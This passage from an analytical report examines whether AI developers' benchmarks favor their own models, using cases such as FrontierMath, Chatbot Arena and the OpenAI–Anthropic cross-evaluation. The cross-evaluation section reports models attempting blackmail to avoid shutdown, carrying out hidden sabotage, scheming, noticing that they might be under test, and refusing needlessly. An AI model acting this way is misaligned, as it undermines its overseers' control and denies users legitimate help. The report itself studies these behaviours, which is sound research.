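OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with rival models at its launch in the same year had a different mismatch. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when it could write out its reasoning, but the rivals' scores came from tests without written reasoning. With the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which is 1.5 points lower. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method in a caption but did not make clear that the rivals had used another. An outsider who reran GPT-4o with written reasoning would have confirmed the 88.7% without detecting the mismatch.

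### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rivals had solved about 2%.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. After the o3 announcement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing as an independent check. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

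In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that it regretted not having insisted on openness with the mathematicians, and that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train models on the problems. It added that OpenAI benefits from having a test its models have not seen. That is a sensible reason to believe OpenAI, but a ban on training does not stop a company that can see the problems from using them to improve its prompts and harness or to choose between versions of a model.

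TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI tested o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI released it to the public, and got a score well below the announced one. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap that Epoch AI had already found for the smaller o3-mini.

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | over 32% | 11% |
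| o3 | over 25% | about 10% |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance. The 15-point gap for o3 has a standard error of about 4 points if OpenAI used the 180 problems in the early version of the test and Epoch AI used its later set of 290.

There are several innocent explanations for the gap between the 25% that OpenAI claimed for o3 and the 10% found in independent testing. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The organizers of another test, the ARC Prize, had tried an early version of o3 and said that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it had tuned the public model for speed. OpenAI had also given some warning. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said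 in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*), and OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result.

The o3-mini figures support the explanation that the test setup affected the scores. OpenAI gave o3-mini a tool for running Python code and reported a higher score for it than for the larger o3. In Epoch AI's tests, the two models did about equally well. OpenAI's figures were therefore probably real results, but for systems that most customers could not use. Comparing them with rivals' 2% was misleading unless the rivals' models had the same advantages in computing power and tools.

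None of this shows whether OpenAI gained anything from its access to the problems. One could test that by comparing OpenAI's lead over its rivals on the problems whose solutions it could see with its lead on the 50 whose solutions it could not. But with only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the test could detect a very large advantage but not one of five points.

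The benchmark's problems also had errors that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI knew about. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Both organizations' earlier scores therefore came from a partly faulty test. The benchmark now has 338 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

Scores for OpenAI's earlier o1 model differed in a similar way on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. Reiter (2025) writes that Alejandro Cuadron ran the benchmark on o1 himself and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the setup. Reiter thinks the change was perhaps justifiable, but it made comparisons with other models on the leaderboard meaningless.

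### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users ask their own questions and vote between replies from two anonymous models, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests. Developers don't write the questions or grade the answers, which should remove most ways of favoring their own models, but they do choose which model to enter.

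Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. In the months before the Llama 4 launch, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after their own model appeared in fewer contests than expected.

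Picking the best of several versions raises the expected score, for the same reason that picking the best of ten prompts does. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, then

expected gain = σ × e(N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and e(N) depends only on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a σ of 10 points, Meta's 27 versions would give it an expected gain of 20 points.

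The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on the spread, σ, and the two sides disagree about its value. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which imply σ values of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5.

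A σ of 5 is close to what random variation in the votes would produce alone. LMArena is right that this part of the gain disappears as new votes come in, because a lucky version's later votes will be ordinary. But versions can also differ in how much voters like them, and a gain from picking the most popular one will last. LMArena considers such a gain legitimate because the company has used the leaderboard to find its best model.

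Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The two scores' margins of error overlap, as LMArena points out, but a company that can publish the higher score still gains from the luck. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. This gap may also be partly luck, since each score had a margin of error of 18 to 29 points.

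Whether it is fair to pick the voters' favorite depends on what voters reward. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, says that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, this version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Surge AI's staff also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers are poor judges, but the Maverick reply illustrates how a model can become more popular without becoming more useful.

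Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's ordinary training data with Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

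LMArena also denies that it favored large companies. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised to state the policy more explicitly. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will also mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes should correct for most of the luck in the score, but not for the advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes.

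In an earlier reply, LMArena said it published only the score of the model that a company released. This disappointed Willison, because a company that can test dozens of versions and hide the failures has a strong incentive to do so. The public could also have learned from the hidden scores how reliably each company makes good models. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guaranteed the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

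### Why an accurate score doesn't clear a developer's own test

Meta's reported score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond differed from Epoch AI's measurement by 2.8 points. This was the largest gap among the eight companies, but it was not statistically significant. A company can therefore report a nearly accurate score on one test while tuning a special version of the same model for another.

An outside rerun has a more basic limit, which comes from what it holds constant. Suppose a developer writes its own coding test. Its model's lead over a rival on that test is

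reported lead = true lead + advantage from the questions + advantage from the grading + advantage from the way the developer ran the test.

An outside lab that reruns the same questions with the same grader changes only how the models are run. Suppose the developer's model is really 4 points better than a rival at coding, and the choice of tasks adds another 6 points to its lead. The developer reports scores of 80 and 70. The outside lab runs both models carefully and gets the same scores, even though 6 points of the 10-point lead come from the choice of tasks.

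When models have seen a test during training, an outsider who runs it will get the same inflated scores as the developer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the models OpenAI examined had seen at least some of the benchmark's problems and solutions, which made them more likely to succeed. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

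An accurate score on a neutral test is some evidence of a company's honesty, but a developer can favor its own model without being dishonest. Accurate reporting is also easier on a test like GPQA Diamond, because other people wrote the questions and set the answers, no judge has to assess the quality of an essay, and anyone can expose an exaggerated score by repeating the test. None of these safeguards apply when a company writes a private test and grades it with its own model. A small gap between reported and outside scores on GPQA Diamond therefore doesn't show how large that company's advantage is on a test it wrote.

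## How developers' models place on the tests they build

If developers' tests favor their own models, a developer's model should rank first on the developer's own tests unusually often. Nobody has a complete record of how often that happens, because companies keep many of their tests private and choose which of the others to announce. The published results differ a lot between fields. Developers' models nearly always do well on their own benchmarks for reading documents, while the largest AI developers have published several tests on which a rival's model ranked first.

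### What companies put in their announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Developers had wholly or partly built 36 of these (16%) and tested their own models on them. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared with only one model, so readers can't use most of these tests to compare companies. Developers' own tests explain only a small part of this. Even if no other company used any of those 36 tests, at least 110 of the 146 came from someone other than the company that highlighted them. Some were probably too specialized for other companies to use, since the survey also covers models that generate images, audio and video.

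Companies also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Home-made tests are more common among the newer benchmarks. About 19 of the 36 home-made tests dated from 2025, compared with about 65 of all 231 benchmarks, so about 29% of the new benchmarks were home-made, compared with 10% of the older ones. Baack and colleagues describe this as a growing trend, which may be right, but one year of announcements isn't enough to establish it. A company can highlight its own test as soon as it is finished, while an outsider's test needs time to become known, so home-made tests might be overrepresented among new benchmarks in any year.

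The survey is good evidence that companies have a lot of freedom in choosing their tests. It didn't record scores, so it can't show whether they used that freedom to make their models look better. A company might highlight an unusual test because its model won, or because no existing test covered a new feature. The survey also left out technical documents such as model cards, where companies often report less flattering results.

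### Ten makers in the top three

In *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, Omer (2026) collected the September 1, 2026 standings from 13 public leaderboards for software that turns scanned pages and PDF files into usable text. On ten of them, a company or research group connected with the benchmark had entered its own product. All ten products were in the top three, and seven were first.

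| Benchmark | Connected product | Place |
|---|---|---|
| ParseBench | LlamaParse Agentic | 1 |
| Nanonets IDP Leaderboard | Nanonets OCR-3 | 1 |
| OpenDataLoader Bench | OpenDataLoader | 1 |
| Unstructured SCORE | Unstructured | 1 |
| RealDocBench | Extend | 1 |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto Deep Extract | 1 |
| MORE | Tencent's HunyuanOCR | 1 |
| OmniDocBench | MinerU2.5-Pro | 2 |
| olmOCR-Bench | olmOCR 2 | 3 |
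| MDPBench | MonkeyOCRv2-B | 3 |

The count comes from Artifex, which makes PDF software and so competes with some of these companies. Artifex had not published its own benchmark, and Omer writes that if it did, its product would probably finish near the top too.

Luck can't explain this result. If each leaderboard had 20 equally good products, a given product would have a 15% chance of finishing in the top three, and the chance of all ten makers' products doing so would be less than one in 100 million. But the products differ in quality, and a company that builds a document-reading benchmark probably specializes in reading documents, so it may well have one of the best products.

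Results on other people's tests help distinguish between these explanations. Tencent's HunyuanOCR came first on MORE, which Tencent researchers created, but 18th on OmniDocBench. The research institute Ai2 built olmOCR 2, which came third on Ai2's own benchmark. A version of olmOCR 2 came 21st out of 22 on the table-reading part of PDF Parse Bench.

These two examples are striking, but Omer doesn't give such results for all ten products. The olmOCR comparison is also uneven, because a product can read ordinary pages well and tables badly. A fuller check would compare each product's average rank on its maker's benchmark with its average rank on the others, using the same version and the same kind of task.

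Makers' ties to their benchmarks also vary. For example, Reducto sponsored LongExtractionBench, while LlamaIndex published ParseBench itself. The count uses rankings from September 2026, which may differ from those at release because rivals can overtake a maker and a maker can keep improving its product against its own test.

### The tests that nobody publishes

Omer attributes the makers' success partly to the innocent advantages in task choice, elicitation and practice described earlier. Another reason is that a company is less likely to publish a benchmark on which its product loses, even if the test itself gives no model an advantage.

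Suppose companies build 100 tests, each comparing five equally good products, including the maker's own. The maker will come first on about 20. If companies publish all 20 of those but only nine of the other 80, makers will come first on 20 of the 29 published tests, or 69%. This nearly matches the seven in ten that Omer found, even though every score in this example is accurate and no test was designed to favor its maker.

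More generally, if p is the chance that the maker wins and b is the share of its lost tests that it publishes, then

share of published tests that the maker wins = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × b],

assuming that it publishes every test it wins. With five equal products, p is 0.2. If companies published half of the tests they lost, they would win 33% of the published ones. If they published none, they would win 100%.

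A company's published benchmarks can favor its own model even if it never hides a finished one. Its engineers may try several ideas for a test, lose interest in those that make the model look ordinary, and spend another six months on the one that shows the model's strengths. They may not think of the abandoned ideas as benchmarks.

Nobody knows how many such tests there are, so Omer's count can't show how much of the pattern comes from selective publication. That may not matter much to someone choosing a product. If makers rarely publish their losses, a maker's first place on its own benchmark is weak evidence that its product is the best, even if the test is fair.

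### Three OpenAI tests that a rival won

OpenAI has published several benchmarks on which Anthropic's models did best. In SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, models attempted more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $400,000 and OpenAI's o1 about $380,000. Software tests checked the models' code repairs. When models had to choose which proposal to accept, their answer was correct if it matched the choice of the manager who had originally hired for the job.

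OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests models on producing work such as reports and slide decks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's on nearly half the tasks, and GPT-5's on roughly four in ten. OpenAI said Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

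PaperBench, from April 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the work using rubrics developed with the papers' authors. The winner depended on the harness:

| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21.0% | 13.2% | +7.8 |
| Iterative, which kept agents from stopping early | 16.1% | 24.4% | −8.3 |

Switching to a second harness moved the gap between Claude and o1 by 16 points and put o1 first. OpenAI acknowledged that the second harness's prompts suited its own models better, and in the paper's summary it named Claude as the best agent tested.

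As with Anthropic's political test, a rival's win doesn't rule out a small bias toward the developer's own models. Claude led by only about two percentage points on OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, for instance, and might have led by more on a neutral test.

OpenAI also had reasons to publish a test that it lost. A benchmark like GDPval shows that AI can do valuable office work, which helps every company that sells AI. It also gives OpenAI's engineers a public target, and an early loss can make a later win more convincing. First place can change quickly. In December 2025, less than three months after publishing GDPval, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9% of the tasks.

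### Twelve benchmarks from the largest developers

The table below adds nine benchmarks to these three. OpenAI built IndQA, which tests knowledge of Indian languages and culture, and FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems. Google's SimpleQA Verified is a corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. Meta's Gaia2 tests agents in a simulated environment with apps such as email and a calendar. The other five were described earlier: HealthBench, FACTS Grounding, Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's test of political even-handedness and its pilot of Petri.

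To qualify, a benchmark had to come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, date from 2025 or 2026, and compare at least one of the maker's models with a rival's. It also needed results that show which model or models did best.

| Benchmark | Maker | Judge or standard | Leader at release | Maker's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (January 2025) | Google | Gemini, GPT and Claude models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | First |
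| SWE-Lancer (February 2025) | OpenAI | Software tests and managers' choices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second |
| PaperBench (April 2025) | OpenAI | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second |
| HealthBench (May 2025) | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | o3 | First |
| SimpleQA Verified (September 2025) | Google | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First |
| GDPval (September 2025) | OpenAI | Human professionals | Claude Opus 4.1 | Second |
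| Gaia2 (September 2025) | Meta | Software checks and a Llama model | GPT-5 | Near the bottom |
| Petri pilot (2025) | Anthropic | Language model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | In the top two |
| Political even-handedness (2025) | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Third |
| IndQA (November 2025) | OpenAI | Language model | GPT-5 | First |
| FrontierScience (December 2025) | OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | First |
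| Humanity's First Exam (November 2026) | Google | Answer key | GPT-6.2 Astra | Below first |

The maker's model came first on five of the 12 tests, a rival's came first on six, and the Petri pilot was too close to count either way. If four companies were equally likely to win each test, a maker would win about three, and would win five or more about 16% of the time. So these results look much less one-sided than the document-reading count.

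That calculation is only a rough guide, because the 12 aren't a random sample. The list is incomplete and favors well-known benchmarks. Tests on which a rival beat the developer's own model may be overrepresented, because such results are surprising and attract attention. If companies withhold tests their own models lose, that would have the opposite effect. Only one of the 12 dates from 2026, so the table is also weak evidence about current practice.

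Some prominent tests don't qualify. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI built it. OpenAI released BrowseComp, its 2025 test of finding obscure facts online, with results only for its own models. Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates evaluation suites, along with benchmarks for four behaviors, including self-preferential bias, but the benchmarks give separate results for each behavior instead of one ranking. xAI's best-known benchmark, RealWorldQA, dates from 2024, and xAI's model came first on it.

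Some developers used their own models as judges and still didn't place first. OpenAI's o3-mini graded PaperBench, a Llama model helped grade Gaia2, and Claude graded the political test, but a rival developer's model placed first on each. Google's model placed first on Google's SimpleQA Verified, which an OpenAI model graded. None of these results measures the judges' self-preference.

Timing may explain some of the developers' wins on their own tests. OpenAI published FrontierScience within a week of releasing GPT-5.2, when its rivals' best models were somewhat older. A developer can choose to publish a test just after releasing a strong model, which improves its chance of placing first even if the questions and grading are fair.

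IndQA shows how one benchmark can both favor and handicap its developer's models. OpenAI filtered out questions that its own strongest models answered well, which put those models at a disadvantage, but GPT-5 still came first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the handicap is unknown, so we can't tell how far ahead GPT-5 would have been on the unfiltered questions.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

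A better comparison would run two companies' models through both companies' test suites. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this with their safety tests in June and July 2025 and published the results in August. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

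OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public interface, usually with reasoning turned on. It tested how well they follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), avoid false statements, and avoid scheming (deception or other misconduct in pursuit of a goal). To test for scheming, it ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated workplaces.

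Anthropic relied more on conversations that other models conducted. According to an online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions. A separate investigator agent examined each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns each. Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios, such as one in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

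| Test | Whose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Keeping a phrase secret | OpenAI | Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini |
| Following the system's instructions over the user's | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting known jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude |
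| Refusing to give a student the answer | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did very well |
| Answering factual questions | OpenAI | Claude made fewer errors, o3 gave more correct answers |
| Avoiding scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | Claude models and o3 did much better than the others |
| Not encouraging delusions | Anthropic | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 had the most problems |
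| Reporting crimes without being asked | Anthropic | Opus 4 did this most often, by a small margin |
| Avoiding blackmail | Anthropic | All the models sometimes attempted it |
| Carrying out hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often |
| Avoiding needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 refused most often |

Success on the sabotage test is a sign of danger. Anthropic attributed Claude's higher success mainly to its greater general ability as an agent. After accounting for this ability, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage.

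OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests don't always rank their developer's own models first. Claude did best on some of OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions, and Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. The two sets of tests have no common scale, so one can't calculate a double difference, which is o3's lead over Opus 4 on OpenAI's tests minus its lead on Anthropic's, but one can check whether the two models' order changes.

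OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4 placed in mostly the same order whichever of the two companies built the tests. In OpenAI's tests, o3 did better than Opus 4 on jailbreaks and scheming but slightly worse on conflicting instructions. It also did better overall in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's older-style models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also ranked similarly against Claude in both companies' tests. They were easier to jailbreak than Claude in OpenAI's tests and more willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's.

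The exception is o4-mini, which scored slightly higher than the Claude models on OpenAI's jailbreak test but was much more willing than they were to help with misuse on Anthropic's tests. Home advantage would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between the tests. OpenAI disguised harmful requests with tricks such as codes and translations, while Anthropic's testers often got help from o4-mini with little more than a direct request. A model could be good at spotting tricks and still be too willing to answer direct requests.

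### How the tests favored or handicapped their makers

OpenAI's jailbreak test offers a rare direct look at how grading can favor a developer's own models. An automatic grader scored answers to 60 harmful questions, each asked in about 20 variations. OpenAI inspected the errors by hand and found that the grader often mistook careful answers for harmful ones. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude, which tended to redirect the user where another model might refuse outright.

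In one example, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and people with disabilities asked how to keep them out without breaking the law. The grader marked Sonnet 4's refusal as a success, but marked Opus 4's answer as a failure when it told the landlord to use the same lawful criteria for every applicant. OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

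OpenAI found the problem by reading many of the answers. If it had published only the automatic scores, its reasoning models would have kept a mostly undeserved advantage.

The choice of harmful questions may also have helped OpenAI, which selected them to cover things its own policies forbid. If Anthropic's policies allow an answer that OpenAI's prohibit, Claude can follow its training correctly and still fail. That would be reasonable in a test of compliance with OpenAI's policies, but less reasonable in a test of safety in general.

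In the main comparison for another test, OpenAI did not use a setting that would have helped its models. The test asked models to tutor students in mathematics without revealing the answer. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, which ranks above the user's requests. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI used only system messages for the main comparison.

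Several of OpenAI's tests probably put its own models at a disadvantage. Human testers found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI nevertheless found almost no difference in scheming between the two companies' models. Like adversarial filtering, developing tests against one company's models concentrates on their known weaknesses, so equal results don't prove that the two companies' models were equally safe.

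On the factual tests, which model wins can depend on how answers are scored. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors. Claude often refused to answer, up to 70% of the time on some tests. On SimpleQA, o3 and Claude had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions, another answers 30, and each gets half of its answers right. The first has 45 correct answers and 45 errors, and the second has 15 of each. The first model leads by 30 points if the test counts correct answers but trails by 30 if it counts errors. A developer that dislikes refusals will naturally count correct answers, while one that dislikes errors will count those instead. OpenAI reported both sides of this trade-off, though it described Claude's caution as a limit on its usefulness.

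Anthropic's tests had different problems. The *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summary says that Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score and summarize the results, which could have introduced bias. Most of its tests also gave models tools through a text-based method, against OpenAI's advice for its own interface. This may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. Some tests required writing the start of a model's answer, which OpenAI's interface doesn't let outsiders do.

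According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. A developer's tools can therefore affect which rival models it tests, as well as how they score.

o3 did well in most respects despite a Claude-based judge and possibly unsuitable tools, which makes its good results more convincing. The same weaknesses make o4-mini's poor results less certain. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 was the most robust, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with abuse more often. That is a fair summary of Anthropic's half of the tests, but the results of OpenAI's half were more mixed.

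Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. OpenAI said differences in access and its greater familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. The scenarios were also artificial, and some models' reasoning included statements that the scenario might be a test. The exchange covered only safety, so it can't show whether either company's coding or office-work tests favor its own models.

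Each company also knew that the other would publish results at the same time. That may have made them more careful to find grading errors and disclose weaknesses than they would be in an ordinary product announcement. The exchange shows that two developers can test each other's models without obvious favoritism, but they may test differently without outside scrutiny.

### The second exchange that fell through

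OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another round of testing each other's models in 2026. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarized the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercially available models for weaknesses and possible dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data.

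*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage. The deal would have excluded unreleased models, so neither company could have checked the other's newest model before its announcement, when a developer's own scores usually attract the most attention.

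## Measuring and reducing home advantage in a whole suite

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they used different questions, tools and graders, any of which could have caused a difference between their results. Most of the experiments described earlier, by contrast, measured only one step, usually the judge. A company's suite can favor its own model a little at every step, so a full measurement has to cover the steps both separately and together.

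### A crossed design

The questions, the harness and the judge can each come from developer A, from its rival B or from a neutral party, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of a test. Both developers' models take every version, and the result to compare is A's lead over B. The table shows invented results for five of the versions:

| Questions | Harness | Judge | A's lead | Change from the neutral version |
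|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 2 | |
| A's | Neutral | Neutral | 5 | +3 |
| Neutral | A's | Neutral | 3 | +1 |
| Neutral | Neutral | A's | 4 | +2 |
| A's | A's | A's | 10 | +8 |

Suppose developer A's questions alone add 3 points to its model's lead, its harness alone adds 1 and its judge alone adds 2, but using all three together adds 8. The 2 points beyond their sum come from combining them. For example, A's engineers may have tuned the harness on A's questions, or A's judge may accept mistakes in A's answer key that a neutral judge would catch. Testing each one separately would miss this effect.

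If the neutral version is fair, A's true lead is 2 points and its home advantage is 8. But a third-party harness can suit one model far better than another, as Pi did when it put Claude 30 points behind GPT. Using several neutral harnesses reduces this problem. B's versions can also replace the neutral ones, but the resulting double difference measures only the two companies' combined favor toward their own models.

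All the question writers should also work from the same brief. If A writes about spreadsheets and B writes about contracts, the comparison will mix the effect of topic choice with the effects of the wording and the answer key. A second round in which the writers choose their own topics would show how much topic choice adds to the home advantage, although some of that increase may reflect a model's real skill at those topics.

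Judges can grade saved answers, so the full design needs only nine runs per model, one for each pairing of questions and harness. Each of the three judges then grades all nine. Some experiments already cover parts of the design. In *BenchBench*, Zheng and colleagues crossed question writers with the models that answered, and Awuni and colleagues had every family of judges compare every pair of candidate families.

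### Estimating the home effect from published scores

Published scores allow a cheaper but rougher test, using the regression

score = model ability + benchmark difficulty + h × home + error.

Here "home" is 1 if the model's developer made the benchmark and 0 if it didn't, and h is the home effect in points. The difficulty term is lower for harder benchmarks. Suppose two developers have each built a benchmark:

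| | A's benchmark | B's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 |

Model A leads by 10 points on its own developer's benchmark and by 2 on B's. In the regression, the 10-point lead is A's true lead plus the home effect h, and the 2-point lead is the true lead minus h. The true lead is therefore 6 points and h is 4, half the double difference of 8. A neutral benchmark would show whether the two developers gain equally from their own benchmarks. If model A led by 5 points on the neutral one, A's home effect would be 5 and B's would be 3.

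This only works if rival models have scores on the developer's benchmark. If only A's models have taken A's test, high scores could come from an easy test or a large home effect, and the regression can't separate the two.

Points also mean different things at different places on the scale, because a model that scores 97% has little room to improve. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, handle this by fitting a curve to each benchmark:

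expected score = Φ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and Φ turns the result into a proportion between 0 and 1. If a is 1, a difference of half a unit in ability is worth about 20 points in the middle of the scale but only about 3 points near 97%. One could add the home effect to this formula by replacing θ with θ + h × home, so that h would be a gain in ability units.

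Lin and Lin also compiled suitable data in WildScores, a collection of 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. It covers 10.3% of the possible combinations. They built it to study how to combine benchmarks into one ranking, and their formula doesn't account for who made each benchmark. Anyone using WildScores to estimate h would have to add that information, including who paid for tests such as FrontierMath.

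The collection has two weaknesses for this purpose. It includes only benchmarks with scores for at least 15 configurations, which probably excludes many tests that developers made themselves and rivals didn't use. Also, 38 of the benchmarks mix scores from different versions or settings, and removing them leaves 3,621 scores on 110 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* found that developers seldom publish enough settings to fix this. But Lin and Lin matched 824 of the scores, on 13 benchmarks, with outside measurements by Artificial Analysis. Comparing the pairs could show how much of a developer's score comes from the way it ran the test.

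### Specialization and selective publication

A developer that specializes will appear to have a home effect even if its benchmarks are fair. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension explained about half the variation in benchmark scores. Models scored high on the next dimension, which was only borderline significant, if they were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

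*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found a similar pattern by predicting 34 models' GPQA Diamond scores from their SWE-bench Verified scores. Google's models did 5.5 points better on the science questions than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's did 6.9 points worse. If Anthropic published a coding benchmark, this difference could appear in the regression as a home effect. The specialization isn't stable, since the later Claude Opus 4.7 did 2.9 points better on science than predicted.

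A statistical model can separate home advantage from skill by including a term for each developer's strength in each kind of task, estimated from other people's benchmarks. In coding, for example, the home effect is the developer's gain on its own test beyond its usual strength. This fails if the developer made the only benchmark for a skill, because the term would then include the home effect.

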